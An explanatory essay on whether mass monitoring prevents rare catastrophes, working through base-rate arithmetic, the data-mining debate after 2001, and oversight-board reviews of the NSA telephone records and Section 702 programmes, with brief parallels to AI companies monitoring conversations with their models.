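# Does mass monitoring prevent rare catastrophic misuse? The evidence from bulk surveillance and from AI

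## What mass monitoring is and how its value can be measured

Mass monitoring means recording or scanning the activity of a whole population of users, most of whom are not suspected of anything. Governments have monitored telephone calls and internet traffic this way, chiefly to find terrorists. AI companies monitor conversations with their models to find people who want help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and some policymakers want sellers of computing power to monitor their customers in a similar way. It is hard to find out whether these schemes prevent disasters, partly because such disasters are rare and partly because of secrecy.

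Intelligence agencies distinguish between bulk and targeted collection. Bulk collection gathers data mostly about people of no intelligence interest. Targeted collection gathers the communications of particular people or accounts that an agency has chosen in advance for a stated reason. Either kind can include the content of a message or only its metadata, meaning the numbers, times and durations that describe a communication without revealing what anyone said.

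The line between bulk and targeted collection is blurry, and official definitions have drawn it in odd places. A 2014 White House directive called collection "bulk" if it used no search term or identifier to narrow the intake. *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a National Research Council study for the US Director of National Intelligence, pointed out that under this definition, gathering everything that matches the word "Syria" would count as targeted, however many people it swept in, while tapping a line that carries one person's traffic would count as bulk if the agency applied no search term. The committee preferred to ask whether a significant portion of the data has nothing to do with current targets, and it accepted that this makes the distinction a matter of degree. It also treated data as collected only once an agency has stored them for more than a few hours. By that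 convention, a program that reads every message and immediately discards the innocent ones collects nothing from most people, although it is still mass monitoring because it scans everyone's messages.

Some officials dislike terms such as "mass surveillance". In *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, Anderson (2016), then the UK's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, denied that bulk collection amounts to mass surveillance, because any decent legal system restricts who may look at the stored data and why. This is a fair point about privacy, but it has less bearing on whether bulk collection works.

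Agencies value bulk data most for its record of the past. If the police identify a new suspect today, they can begin targeted collection immediately, but only data already stored will show whom the suspect phoned last year. An analyst can list everyone in contact with the suspect's number, then everyone in contact with those people, a technique known as contact chaining. The National Research Council concluded in 2015 that no software could fully replace bulk collection for questions of this kind, but it did not say whether the answers were worth the loss of privacy.

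### Blocking, banning and referring

Once a monitor flags someone, its operator can withhold an answer (block), close the account (ban) or tell the authorities (refer). AI companies can do all three. An intelligence agency mostly refers people, either to its own investigators or to the police.

The harm from a mistake depends heavily on the action taken. A biology student whose chatbot wrongly refuses one question loses a few minutes and opens a textbook. Someone whose account is wrongly closed may lose a tool their job depends on and have to appeal. A wrong referral can send armed officers to a stranger's door and take them away from another case. Jonas, an engineer at IBM, and Harper, who worked on information policy at the libertarian Cato Institute, drew the same contrast with junk mail in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). A badly aimed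 advertisement wastes perhaps a dollar and a moment of the recipient's time, so marketers can tolerate being wrong nine times in ten or more, but investigators cannot.

Refusing a request is the easiest response but also the weakest, because a plotter can try other words, another account or another company's model. A ban slows him down somewhat more. Of the three responses, only a referral involves people with the power to search his house.

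### The arithmetic of rare events

How often a flag is right depends on three numbers. The base rate, *p*, is the share of the monitored population that really is doing the thing sought. Sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real cases that the detector flags. The false positive rate, *f*, is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines them into the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged cases that are real:

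PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1−p))

The top line counts the real cases that the detector flags. The bottom line adds the innocent ones it flags as well.

Suppose that a service has a billion users and 100 of them are plotting an attack, so that *p* is one in ten million. Suppose too that the detector is extremely good, with a sensitivity of 99% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 99 of the plotters and about a million other people, so roughly one flag in 10,000 is real.

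Better sensitivity would hardly help, since the detector already finds nearly everyone it is looking for. The problem is the false positive rate, which would have to fall to about one in ten million for half the flags to be real. Few detectors of human intentions are close to that accurate, so operators add a second check. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its errors are independent of the first check's. Both checks then flag about 89 plotters and 10,000 innocent users, so one flag in 113 is now real.

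That calculation depends heavily on the two checks making errors independently. With a false positive rate of 1%, the second check would wrongly flag ten million of a billion people, and the first check's million errors could easily all be among them. This happens when both checks react to the same thing. Two programs that look for alarming words will both flag a novelist who asks how a poisoner might avoid detection, and a human reviewer who sees only the same text may well do so too. If the second check repeats all of the first check's mistakes, it removes no false alarms and only wrongly clears ten plotters.

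| Checks applied | Plotters flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Second check with independent errors | 89 | 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Second check repeats a tenth of the first check's errors | 89 | 109,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Second check repeats all of the first check's errors | 89 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 11,000 |

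Even a modest overlap between the two checks makes the second much less useful, as the third row shows. A second check therefore helps mainly by using different information, such as who the user is or what they have bought.

These figures are optimistic about monitoring in other ways too. They treat each user as a single case, but a program that scans conversations can err on each one. If the 0.1% rate applied to each conversation and each user had a hundred of them a year, errors falling at random would flag about 95 million innocent people at least once. The 99% sensitivity is also a guess that would be hard to confirm. A detector that caught all ten of ten known plotters might still, by the usual statistical standard, have a true sensitivity as low as 74%, and its sensitivity could fall further once future plotters change their habits to avoid it.

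Acting on a flag is worthwhile, on average, if PPV × B is greater than (1 − PPV) × C, where B is the benefit of acting against a real plotter and C is the harm of acting against an innocent person. After the first check alone, B must be more than about 10,000 times C. A brief refusal might meet that condition, if it hinders the plotter. A police visit is harder to justify. At ten hours' work per referral, a million referrals would occupy more than five thousand investigators for a year. After an independent second check, the work would need only about 55 investigators, which a large country could afford, but 10,000 innocent people would still come under investigation. Some people will accept that if each real plotter would otherwise kill thousands. Mass monitoring may therefore be justified, but the case for it depends on error rates that somebody has to measure.

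### Card fraud and terrorism

Banks use software to scan millions of card payments for fraud, and it works well. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials hoped that similar software could pick out terrorists. Jonas and Harper argued that it could not, and their argument depends on the difference between two ways of searching data. Subject-based analysis starts from a known person or thing and traces links outward. Pattern-based analysis, which they called predictive data mining, searches a large population for behaviour that statistically resembles wrongdoing.

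Pattern-based analysis needs examples to learn from. Fraud models draw on many thousands of known frauds a year. Jonas and Harper counted one or two major terrorist attacks every few years, each planned and carried out differently from the last, so there was no stable pattern to extract. Flagging whatever is unusual instead would mostly flag harmless people, and a terrorist could evade the search by behaving normally. Jonas and Harper argued that without good patterns, the false positives become unmanageable. They cited the legal scholar Jeffrey Rosen's estimate that a 99% accurate search of nearly 300 million Americans for the 19 hijackers would flag about three million people.

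They also thought that preventing the September 2001 attacks called for a different approach, which was to pursue known suspects. Two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were already suspects. Both had used their real names to get California driving licences, and al-Hazmi was listed in the San Diego telephone directory. When the FBI began looking for al-Mihdhar in August 2001, it assigned one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead and had 30 days to open a case. The hijackers shared addresses, telephone numbers and a frequent flyer account, so finding these two could have led to others.

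*Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (National Research Council, 2008) reached a similar view with more qualifications. It judged the detection of terrorist plots "vastly more difficult" than commercial uses of data mining. A bank soon learns which payments were fraudulent because customers complain, so it has ground truth, a reliable record of the right answers that it can use to correct its software. It can also clear up a false alarm with a telephone call and tolerate missing a few frauds. Counterterrorism agencies rarely have ground truth, their data are patchy, and a single miss may be a catastrophe. The report called automated identification of terrorists "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" and said officials should never arrest or search anyone based on a data-mining result alone.

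The committee did see some value in searching for patterns that analysts already have reason to fear. A search for preparations like those of past attacks might uncover a plan to copy one, and terrorists who must avoid every method that has worked before have to rely on unproven ones. The committee considered this a real advantage, provided that a match only suggests where humans should look next.

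Kim Taipale, who ran a research centre on technology and security policy, gave the fullest reply to Jonas and Harper in *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs* (2007), his testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee. He accepted their arithmetic and gave his own example, in which a 99.9% accurate classifier applied to 300 million people with 3,000 real targets produces about a hundred false alarms for each true one. But he objected that nobody competent would build a system with one classifier and then act on everything it flagged. Real systems work in stages. They start with a population whose base rate is already above average, screen it loosely, and then apply slower, more accurate checks to those who remain. When a later stage confirms a real case, analysts can follow that person's links to accomplices whom an earlier stage missed.

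He also argued that the shortage of examples could be overcome, because although attacks are rare, the steps towards them, such as identity theft, money transfers through front businesses and weapons purchases, are common enough to study. Software could look for each of these separately and combine the results. Attempts to avoid detection can also form a recognisable pattern. He noted that British forces in Northern Ireland used to watch the side roads near a roadblock to see who turned off.

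Links to known suspects are the strongest part of this reply, because they raise the base rate. Suppose that one in a hundred of a known plotter's contacts is also a plotter. If the detector in the worked example screened those contacts with the same error rates, about 91% of the people it flagged would be plotters. The argument from precursor crimes is weaker, because nearly all identity thieves are ordinary criminals. Even a model that may detect identity theft very well would therefore flag few plotters among many other thieves. Taipale himself said that multi-stage screening needed more research in real systems before anyone could know whether its drawbacks were acceptable.

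In a data-mining experiment just after the September 2001 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of a data company, searched American records for people with characteristics that he associated with terrorism, including religion and ethnicity. He produced a list of the 1,200 people he thought most dangerous, and five of the hijackers were on it. Jonas and Harper treated this as a failure, since more than 99% of the names were wrong. But five in 1,200 is about 65,000 times the rate in the general population, and Taipale said that this kind of improvement would help investigators decide where to look. A better objection is that Asher built the list after the attack, when he knew who had done it and how, so it doesn't show how well he would have done before the attack.

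Both camps favour following leads from known suspects. So when an agency credits a success to a large database, it matters whether software identified someone not already under suspicion or an analyst looked up a number the police already had. In the second case, a targeted request to the telephone company might have worked as well.

### Why a quiet record proves little

Counting incidents is a simple way to measure whether monitoring reduces frequent harms, because it doesn't require understanding the mechanism. A bank that suffers ten thousand frauds a year will notice within a week if new software halves them. Disasters are too rare to provide enough data for this method.

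Take a disaster with a 1% chance of happening each year, and a programme that either halves that risk or does nothing. The probability of *n* years without a disaster is 0.995ⁿ if the programme works and 0.99ⁿ if it does not. Dividing the first by the second gives the strength with which a quiet record favours "it works" over "it does nothing". After 20 quiet years the ratio is 1.1 to 1, which is barely any evidence. To reach 20 to 1, a reasonable standard for being fairly confident, *n* must satisfy

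(0.995 / 0.99)ⁿ = 20

and so *n* is ln 20 divided by ln (0.995 / 0.99), or about 595. The programme would need roughly 600 years without a disaster. Even a perfect programme, one that removed the risk altogether, would need about 300.

Even a programme that worked would be unlikely to produce such a record. With the risk at 0.5% a year, the chance of going 595 years without a disaster is only about 5%. A single disaster would also be weak evidence, favouring the hypothesis that the programme does nothing by just 2 to 1. The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes for six centuries. In practice, the threat changes from year to year and governments introduce several defences at once, which makes it even harder to tell how much any one of them helped.

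Smaller attacks happen more often and would give more data, but a programme may work against lone attackers with knives and not against a careful group with a pathogen, or the other way round.

### Unique contribution

Reviewers therefore examine individual investigations. They reconstruct what each source supplied and when, to find the programme's unique contribution, which is any information that investigators did not already have and could not have got in time by other means. Just Security, a website on national security law, recounts that Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall used this standard in 2013 when they asked whether the US telephone records programme had produced any "uniquely valuable intelligence". A review group appointed by President Obama similarly asked whether any outcome would have been different without the programme.

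The agencies themselves mostly measure value in other ways. ODNI's *Processes for Assessing the Efficacy and Value of Intelligence Programs* (2016), a paper from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes counting the reports each source generates and how often other intelligence products cite them, as well as a survey in which experts divide a thousand imaginary coins among sources according to their value. These methods can show that officials read and like the material, but not that the same information was unavailable elsewhere, so a source that duplicates another may score very well. The paper rightly argues against judging programmes only by plots stopped, since intelligence can also reveal how a terrorist group is organised and who pays for it.

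Anderson thought it "unduly simplistic" to require that a power had stopped an attack or led to an arrest on its own, because investigators nearly always combine information from different sources. He asked whether a power had contributed significantly and, separately, whether less intrusive means could have achieved the same result.

If an informant, a telephone record and a foreign agency's tip would each have exposed a plot by itself, none of them made a unique contribution, even though investigators would have missed the plot if they had lost all three. If investigators needed all three, each can be credited with the whole success, and adding up those credits would count one plot as three. Unique contribution is therefore the right test for deciding whether to close one programme while keeping the rest, but not for deciding whether to close several together.

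The method has weaknesses that no choice of test can fix, the most obvious being secrecy. After the Senate hearing *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Harper (2007) told senators in writing that the programmes were so obscure that it was difficult to say which ones mined data, let alone whether the mining worked. Insiders did not always know more. In 2008 a National Research Council committee found "little evidence of any effective evaluation" of the automated programmes then in use, and recommended that agencies show any such evidence to their overseers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews American counterterrorism programmes, has argued that policymakers and courts cannot weigh a programme's benefits against its intrusions without findings on its efficacy.

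Reviewers with full security clearance still depend on the agencies to find the cases, and agencies remember their successes more readily than their failures. Ten good results would be impressive if the agencies had used a power twenty times but might be luck if they had used it ten thousand times, and the ten write-ups would read the same either way. Anderson recognised this, and held that a few success stories, however well documented, could not establish the overall value of a power. He also asked for failures, figures on how often the agencies used each power, and internal papers that staff had written to set their own priorities rather than to win an argument. That is about as much as an outsider can do, though it still relies on the agencies to search their own files.

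Deterrence is harder to measure, because someone who abandons a plot for fear of detection never becomes a case that a review could count. Defenders of mass monitoring can fairly point this out, but the argument supports some programmes more than others. A programme that the public has never heard of can deter only those who suspect it exists. A publicly announced programme may deter many people, but it may also send them elsewhere. If an AI company closes in on a would-be poisoner and he stops using its model, the company cannot tell from its own records whether he gave up or downloaded a model that nobody monitors.

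## The US telephone records programme, 2001 to 2019

In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk. The programme ran on the president's authority until May 2006, when the government moved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act. That section let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which hears such requests in secret. The public first heard of the programme on 5 June 2013, when *The Guardian* reported on it using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

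The programme is an unusually good test of bulk collection. Two groups with access to classified files reviewed it within eight months of the leak, and Congress later replaced it with a smaller programme that was also reviewed.

### From one number to millions

Roughly every 90 days, the court ordered certain telephone companies to give the NSA nearly all their call records, and the companies delivered new records daily. Each record listed the two phone numbers and the call's date, time and duration. It did not include names, the content of the call, or the location of a mobile phone. Most of the calls were between people inside the United States. The NSA kept the records for five years.

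Analysts could search this database only by starting from a seed, a telephone number that one of 22 NSA officials had approved after finding a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a particular terrorist organisation. For example, an official might approve a man's number if one intelligence report showed that he had emailed a known terrorist about an operation and another gave his number. The software then returned every number that had been in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop), and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third hop). If an analyst saw something important, the NSA sent the relevant numbers to the FBI or another agency as leads. It sent 277 reports containing about 2,900 numbers in the first three years under the court's supervision.

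This contact chaining is subject-based analysis, in Jonas and Harper's terms, and the NSA said it ran no pattern-based searches on the records. The programme therefore avoided the worst of the base rate problem, at least on the first hop.

The number of contacts grows very quickly in the later hops. In an example from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), every number has 75 contacts that are new to the chain. The third column applies this example to 300 seeds, slightly more than the NSA used in 2012.

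| Hop | Numbers reached from one seed | Numbers reached from 300 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 22,500 |
| Second | 5,625 | 1.7 million |
| Third | 421,875 | 127 million |

Real chains would be smaller, because friends tend to call one another and share contacts. The NSA could also remove numbers with very many callers, which would otherwise connect thousands of strangers. Even so, suspicion of a few hundred numbers could give analysts access to the calling records of a large part of the population. From late 2012 the court allowed the NSA to run every approved seed automatically and to put everything within three hops into a separate database, the corporate store. Analysts could search that store for any foreign intelligence purpose without showing suspicion again.

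Longer chains are also less informative. Suppose a seed has one unknown accomplice. If he is a direct contact, analysts have to pick him out of 75 numbers. If he could be anywhere within two hops, there are 5,700 numbers to consider, and within three hops about 428,000. Adding the third hop therefore removes most of the advantage of starting from a suspect. All five members of the Board recommended dropping the third hop. Rachel Brand, a member who defended the programme, wrote that this would not reduce the programme's operational value.

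The FBI could also obtain the records of a particular number with a subpoena or a national security letter, a written demand that needs no judge's approval. Bulk collection was faster, went back further and covered more contacts. An analyst could see a seed's contacts almost at once, whereas a company might take days or longer to reply. The NSA had five years of records, while regulations required companies to keep theirs for only 18 months. An ordinary request also normally covered only direct contacts.

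Breadth was the most interesting of these advantages. Suppose that a suspect, A, sometimes calls B, whose number investigators don't recognise. If they request records one person at a time, they may have no reason to ask for B's. They would then miss B's calls to another suspect, C, and the possibility that B is the link between A and C.

However, the alternatives could provide some of the same speed, depth and breadth. Between 2003 and 2008, telephone company employees worked inside an FBI office and searched their own firms' databases on request. At least one company could supply the contacts of a suspect's contacts, and another reportedly had records going back 26 years. The useful test of the programme was therefore whether its extra speed, depth and breadth had ever changed the result of a real investigation.

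### Fifty-four successes

After the leak, the intelligence agencies compiled a list of 54 counterterrorism events in which, they said, NSA surveillance had "contributed to a success story", a much weaker claim than having stopped an attack. Officials described several of these events to Congress and in court filings, including a plot to bomb the New York subway. But the list also covered Section 702 surveillance, which collects the content of messages to and from individual foreign targets. Telephone records had played a part in only 12 of the 54 cases.

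The first official body to test the claim was President Obama's Review Group on Intelligence and Communications Technologies, whose members included Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA. *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), the group's report, made 46 recommendations on surveillance and related matters. As Just Security reported, the group judged the information from the telephone records programme "not essential to preventing attacks", and thought that the government could readily have obtained it in time with conventional Section 215 orders for particular records. A congressional intelligence official told NBC News that this finding was "the ballgame". Members of the group repeated the point to the Senate Judiciary Committee the following month and recommended that the bulk collection end, according to *Review Group to Senate* (2014), a notice from the privacy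 organisation EPIC.

### What the Board found in the 12 cases

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board published a much more detailed assessment in January 2014. Its members received classified briefings from the NSA, the FBI, the CIA and others, watched a demonstration of the system, and went through all 12 telephone records cases. For each case, they examined whether the programme had contributed anything that a more targeted request could not have. The board let the agencies check its factual account for mistakes but did not show them its conclusions.

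The agencies had chosen these cases themselves, and presumably chose strong examples of the programme's value. That would have seriously weakened a finding that the programme was valuable, but it makes a negative finding more convincing. The Board sorted the cases into seven kinds of value, and some cases counted under more than one.

| Kind of value | Cases |
|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no American contacts | 5 |
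| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Helping investigators to rank urgent leads | 4 |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 (arguably) |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Discovering a plot | 0 |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 |

The Board could not identify "a single instance involving a threat to the United States" in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

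The subway plot shows how a case could appear on the agencies' list without being evidence for bulk collection. In September 2009 the NSA was monitoring the email of an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan when someone in the United States wrote to him urgently asking for advice on mixing explosives. The FBI used a national security letter to identify the writer as Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver. Agents watched his home and followed him as he drove to New York, where he planned to bomb subway trains. An imam whom investigators had questioned warned Zazi that they were interested in him. Zazi then abandoned the attack and flew home, and the FBI arrested him a week later.

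Monitoring one foreign suspect's email, which is targeted collection, uncovered the plot without the telephone records. The NSA also searched the records and found a previously unknown number belonging to one of Zazi's accomplices, Adis Medunjanin. But the FBI already knew about Medunjanin and his connection to the plot, and did not arrest him until January 2010, so the Board saw no benefit from having the number quickly.

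In two other well-known cases, the NSA gave the FBI telephone connections that the FBI had also found by other means. One involved an early plan to attack the New York Stock Exchange. The other involved David Headley, a Chicago man who pleaded guilty to plotting against a Danish newspaper and helping to organise the 2008 attacks in Mumbai. The same duplication occurred in three more cases that the Board did not name.

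The NSA's and the FBI's copies of a call record may both come from the same entry in a telephone company's files, in which case neither is an independent check on the other. This would weaken the argument that the programme was useful for confirming intelligence.

### Basaaly Moalin

The programme helped to identify an unknown suspect in only one case, which began in 2007. The NSA was tracking a telephone number in Somalia because it was associated with al-Shabaab, an Islamist armed group. It found an indirect connection to a number in San Diego and told the FBI, which noticed that the San Diego number was also linked to ongoing investigations. Using a national security letter and database checks, the FBI identified the number's user as Basaaly Moalin. It had investigated him several years earlier but closed the case for lack of evidence. Agents reopened the case, and in 2013 a court convicted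 Moalin and three other men of sending money to al-Shabaab.

Contact chaining produced a real lead. The connection was indirect, so an ordinary request for the Somali number's direct contacts might have missed it. The Board accepted that conventional methods could have been slower or less likely to succeed, but it also gave reasons to doubt that the programme had been necessary. FBI agents might have noticed for themselves that the same number appeared in several investigations. The NSA had also started from one particular foreign number, and there was no sign that speed or five years of stored records had mattered.

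The public justification for collecting the whole country's call records was to prevent attacks on Americans, but the four men had planned no attack. Their crime was sending money to an armed group in Somalia, and cutting off such funding may well save lives there. Moalin was the only previously unknown terrorism suspect whom the programme had arguably helped to identify in seven years.

### Insurance

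The Board's majority of three recommended ending the programme, partly because they thought Section 215 did not authorise it. Its chairman explained the policy argument to a House committee in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). He said the Board agreed with the commission that had investigated the September 2001 attacks that the government must show that a power "actually materially enhances security" if it wants to keep it.

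Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook dissented. Both agreed that the NSA should drop the third hop and keep records for three years instead of five, but neither wanted to close the programme.

Brand argued that the Board was judging a preventive measure over too short a period, and that the programme's main benefit would come if the country faced another large plot, when a rapid search across several companies' records "could be critical". Some officials made the same argument by comparing the programme to fire insurance or a burglar alarm, which can be worth having even if years pass without a fire or a burglary.

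The majority answered that the programme had already had chances to give warning, but had given no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the attempted car bombing in Times Square in 2010. These misses suggest that the programme was not very reliable, but it could still have detected plots occasionally. If it had a 50% chance of detecting each such plot, it would miss all three one time in eight. If the chance were 20%, it would miss all three about half the time. The Christmas Day bomber also flew in from abroad, so American call records were a poor place to look for him.

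A fairer test of the programme as insurance is whether it could stop attacks that other tools would miss. Brand and several senior officials thought the September 2001 attacks were the best example, and so did Morell. Two weeks after the date of the Review Group's report, he wrote in *The Washington Post* that the programme would probably have prevented them. The programme could have been decisive in 2001 and still have contributed nothing essential between 2006 and 2013.

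The example concerns Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the two hijackers whom Jonas and Harper thought the police could have found by ordinary means. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls at an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen, including some from a man called Khalid. It did not have the number he was calling from, so it did not know he was in San Diego. With a database of American call records, an analyst could have looked up the Yemeni number and found the Californian one.

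But the NSA already knew the Yemeni number. As the Board pointed out, the government could have asked the telephone companies for any calls to or from it, without collecting anyone else's records. The agencies also missed better opportunities. The CIA knew by early 2000 that al-Mihdhar had a visa for the United States, but it did not tell the FBI or put him on a watchlist. In San Diego, he lived with a long-time FBI informant.

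The argument still has some force, because an analyst with a database doesn't need the cooperation from other agencies or companies that was missing in 2000. A search that takes a minute is also more likely to happen than one that requires several letters and a supervisor's signature. These are good reasons to give investigators a fast way to query companies' records about a particular number. The case for storing everybody's records in advance is weaker, unless the companies would otherwise delete the ones that matter, and none of the 12 cases depended on records that the companies had deleted.

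### Ruling out a domestic link

Cook's dissent focused on benefits that the Board had recognised but considered small. She believed the majority had treated the prevention of a specific attack as the most important measure of value, which she thought "unduly narrow". She argued that a tool is also useful if it helps investigators rank leads, check other intelligence or reassure themselves that a foreign plot has no American branch. It could also protect privacy if it let the FBI leave innocent people alone.

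The best evidence for this view is the five cases of what the agencies called negative reporting. In each, the records suggested that nobody in the United States was in contact with a foreign suspect or plot, so investigators could work on something else. The Board questioned whether the programme's usefulness when there was no threat to Americans justified routinely collecting all their call records. This framing is slightly unfair, because investigators cannot know in advance which plots have an American branch, and following false leads leaves them less time for real ones.

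The more serious problem is that a search that finds nothing can mislead. Call records show only ordinary telephone calls through the companies that supplied them. Zazi contacted al-Qaeda's courier by email. If analysts had searched only the call records for the courier's number, they might have found no American contact and wrongly concluded that the plot was entirely foreign. A blank result lowers the probability of a domestic link, but how much depends on how often conspirators use the telephone. Anyone who relied on it too heavily would be worse off than if they had never searched.

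The government could also answer the same question with targeted requests, by asking each company whether any of its customers had been in touch with a given foreign number. This would be slower and would reveal only direct contacts, not the second hop.

Cook also objected that if other tools could do essentially everything the programme did, as the majority maintained, it was not obvious how much additional privacy people lost because of it. She noted that humans looked at the information of fewer than one in a million of the people whose records the NSA held. The majority answered that a subpoena covers the records of people with some connection to an investigation, whereas bulk collection puts everyone's records in government hands, where a future official could misuse them. The majority had found no such misuse at the NSA. The 12 cases cannot settle how much weight to give this risk,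 because that is a question of values.

The dissenters were closer to the majority on effectiveness, though, than the vote suggests. Neither Brand nor Cook pointed to an investigation whose outcome the Board had misjudged. Cook agreed that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as designed, justified its potential risks to privacy, and she urged the agencies to develop proper measures of what such programmes achieve. The disagreement was mainly about what to do while the programme's value was uncertain. Brand would have kept it until someone found an adequate alternative, while the majority would have closed it unless someone could demonstrate its value.

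### The USA Freedom Act programme

Congress banned the bulk collection in the USA Freedom Act of 2015. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, explains that the law's sponsors wanted the intelligence agencies' support, so they created a smaller programme to preserve contact chaining. The phone companies now kept their own records. When the NSA had a court order for a seed number, the companies sent the agency the records of that number and its contacts, out to two hops.

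The new programme was narrower but still large. In 2018 the NSA had only 11 targets but received more than 434 million call records, some of them duplicates, according to the technology news outlet FCW. That is about 39 million records per target. Each record describes one call, and a person may make thousands of calls, so the number of people involved was much lower than the number of records.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Government's Use of the Call Detail Program* (February 2020) found that the programme had cost more than $100 million since 2015 and had led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of the 15 gave the FBI information it did not already have, according to Setzer's summary for the legal website Lawfare, *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* (2020). After one of them, agents looked into a person and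 decided to take no further action. The other concerned a telephone number the authorities already knew about, and it led them to open a foreign intelligence investigation.

That is more than $50 million for each report that contained new information. The NSA used the programme on far fewer seeds than before, so the small number of reports is unsurprising. It is more revealing that 13 of the 15 contained nothing new to the FBI. The Board, then with different members, had found the same duplication in the earlier programme, which ran under a different law.

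Changes in how people communicate help explain the poor return. A telephone company makes a call record because it connects the call and may bill for it. When people call or message each other through an app such as WhatsApp, the telephone company carries the data but usually cannot tell who is in contact with whom, so it has no call record to hand over.

A shift away from ordinary telephone calls hides chains of contacts more than single links. If a suspect's network still conducts half of its relationships by ordinary telephone, and each pair of people chooses independently, a direct contact has a 50% chance of appearing in the records. A chain of two links appears only if both links do, which happens 25% of the time. If the share falls to a fifth, only 4% of two-link chains appear. Calls to dentists, employers and delivery firms continue, so the NSA could still receive hundreds of millions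 of records while the relationships it wanted to find disappeared from them.

Chaining also multiplied mistakes. Companies sometimes sent the NSA records that it had no legal right to receive. Greg Nojeim, a privacy lawyer, told FCW that one bad record on the first hop could lead to a huge number on the second, because the companies would then retrieve the contacts of someone who had never been in touch with the suspect. The NSA suspended the programme in early 2019 because of its limited value, its cost and these errors.

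The Trump administration nevertheless asked Congress to renew the legal authority permanently. In purely financial terms, this version of the insurance argument is not absurd. The programme had cost roughly $30 million a year. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths in an attack on the scale of September 2001 would be a loss of about $30 billion. The programme would pay for itself if it had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of preventing such an attack when nothing else would. A few years of results could not show that the chance was lower than that.

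The same calculation would justify any counterterrorism measure at that price, including many that do nothing. Choosing between them requires some reason to think that the programme's chance of success is as high as one in a thousand. The obvious evidence is its record in smaller cases, where it had mostly produced information the FBI already had. The $30 million might have done more good if spent on investigators, who could also have followed leads from email. Congress let the authority lapse in March 2020.

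## Section 702: surveillance of individual foreign targets

While the NSA was collecting Americans' call records in bulk, it was also collecting the messages of selected foreigners under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Congress added this section in 2008. It lets the government obtain the communications of foreigners abroad from the American companies that carry or store them, without a separate court order for each person. The email surveillance that exposed Najibullah Zazi's subway plot took place under Section 702. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviewed the programme less than six months after its report on the telephone records, and judged it far more favourably.

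### How the collection works

Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to approve the kinds of intelligence the government may seek, along with its rules for choosing targets and for searching and sharing what it collects. The four current kinds are intelligence on foreign governments, terrorism, weapons proliferation and, since 2025, drug trafficking. The court does not approve individual targets.

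An analyst then proposes a target, who must be a foreigner reasonably believed to be abroad. The analyst must also have grounds to expect the target to hold, receive or send intelligence of an approved kind. The government gives an American company the target's email address or telephone number, known as a selector, and the company must hand over the communications to and from that address or number. There were about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to the PCLOB staff's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

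A target doesn't have to be dangerous or even suspected of a crime. An honest foreign diplomat could qualify, because the government may collect intelligence on foreign governments. Judging by the agencies' own figures, analysts rarely break the targeting rules. Between June 2021 and November 2024, the NSA's compliance rate never fell below 99.82%, which means at most about one incident for every 550 selectors. But this rate doesn't measure how many of the targets were worth watching.

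The government cannot target Americans or anyone inside the United States. But when an American writes to a target, the government obtains the exchange, which officials call incidental collection. Analysts at the NSA, the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center can later search the stored messages, including by an American's name or email address. The FBI can search only the messages of targets relevant to its national security investigations, about 3% of the total.

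### Targeted, but very large

The Board concluded in both 2014 and 2023 that Section 702 surveillance is not bulk collection, because an analyst must choose every target individually. On this view, the number of targets, 350,000, doesn't matter. The National Research Council's test, based on how much of the data has nothing to do with current targets, leads to much the same conclusion, because each message should have a target at one end. An American who never communicates with a target should not appear in the data. The Board unanimously thought this made the programme a "relatively poor vehicle to repress domestic dissent".

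Many privacy advocates call Section 702 mass surveillance anyway, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group (Guariglia 2026, *EFF to Congress*). One reason to agree is the number of people who communicate with targets. If each target had 75 contacts, the figure in the Board's telephone example, the government would hold messages from up to 26 million people who were not targets. Most of them would probably be foreigners, but even if only a small percentage were Americans, that would be a lot of people.

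Parts of the programme have also worked more like mass monitoring than the Board's description suggests. Until 2017 the NSA collected some messages that mentioned a target's selector but were neither to nor from the target. To find them, its equipment had to examine the contents of internet traffic from people who were not targets. The NSA voluntarily stopped this collection, and Congress banned it in 2024.

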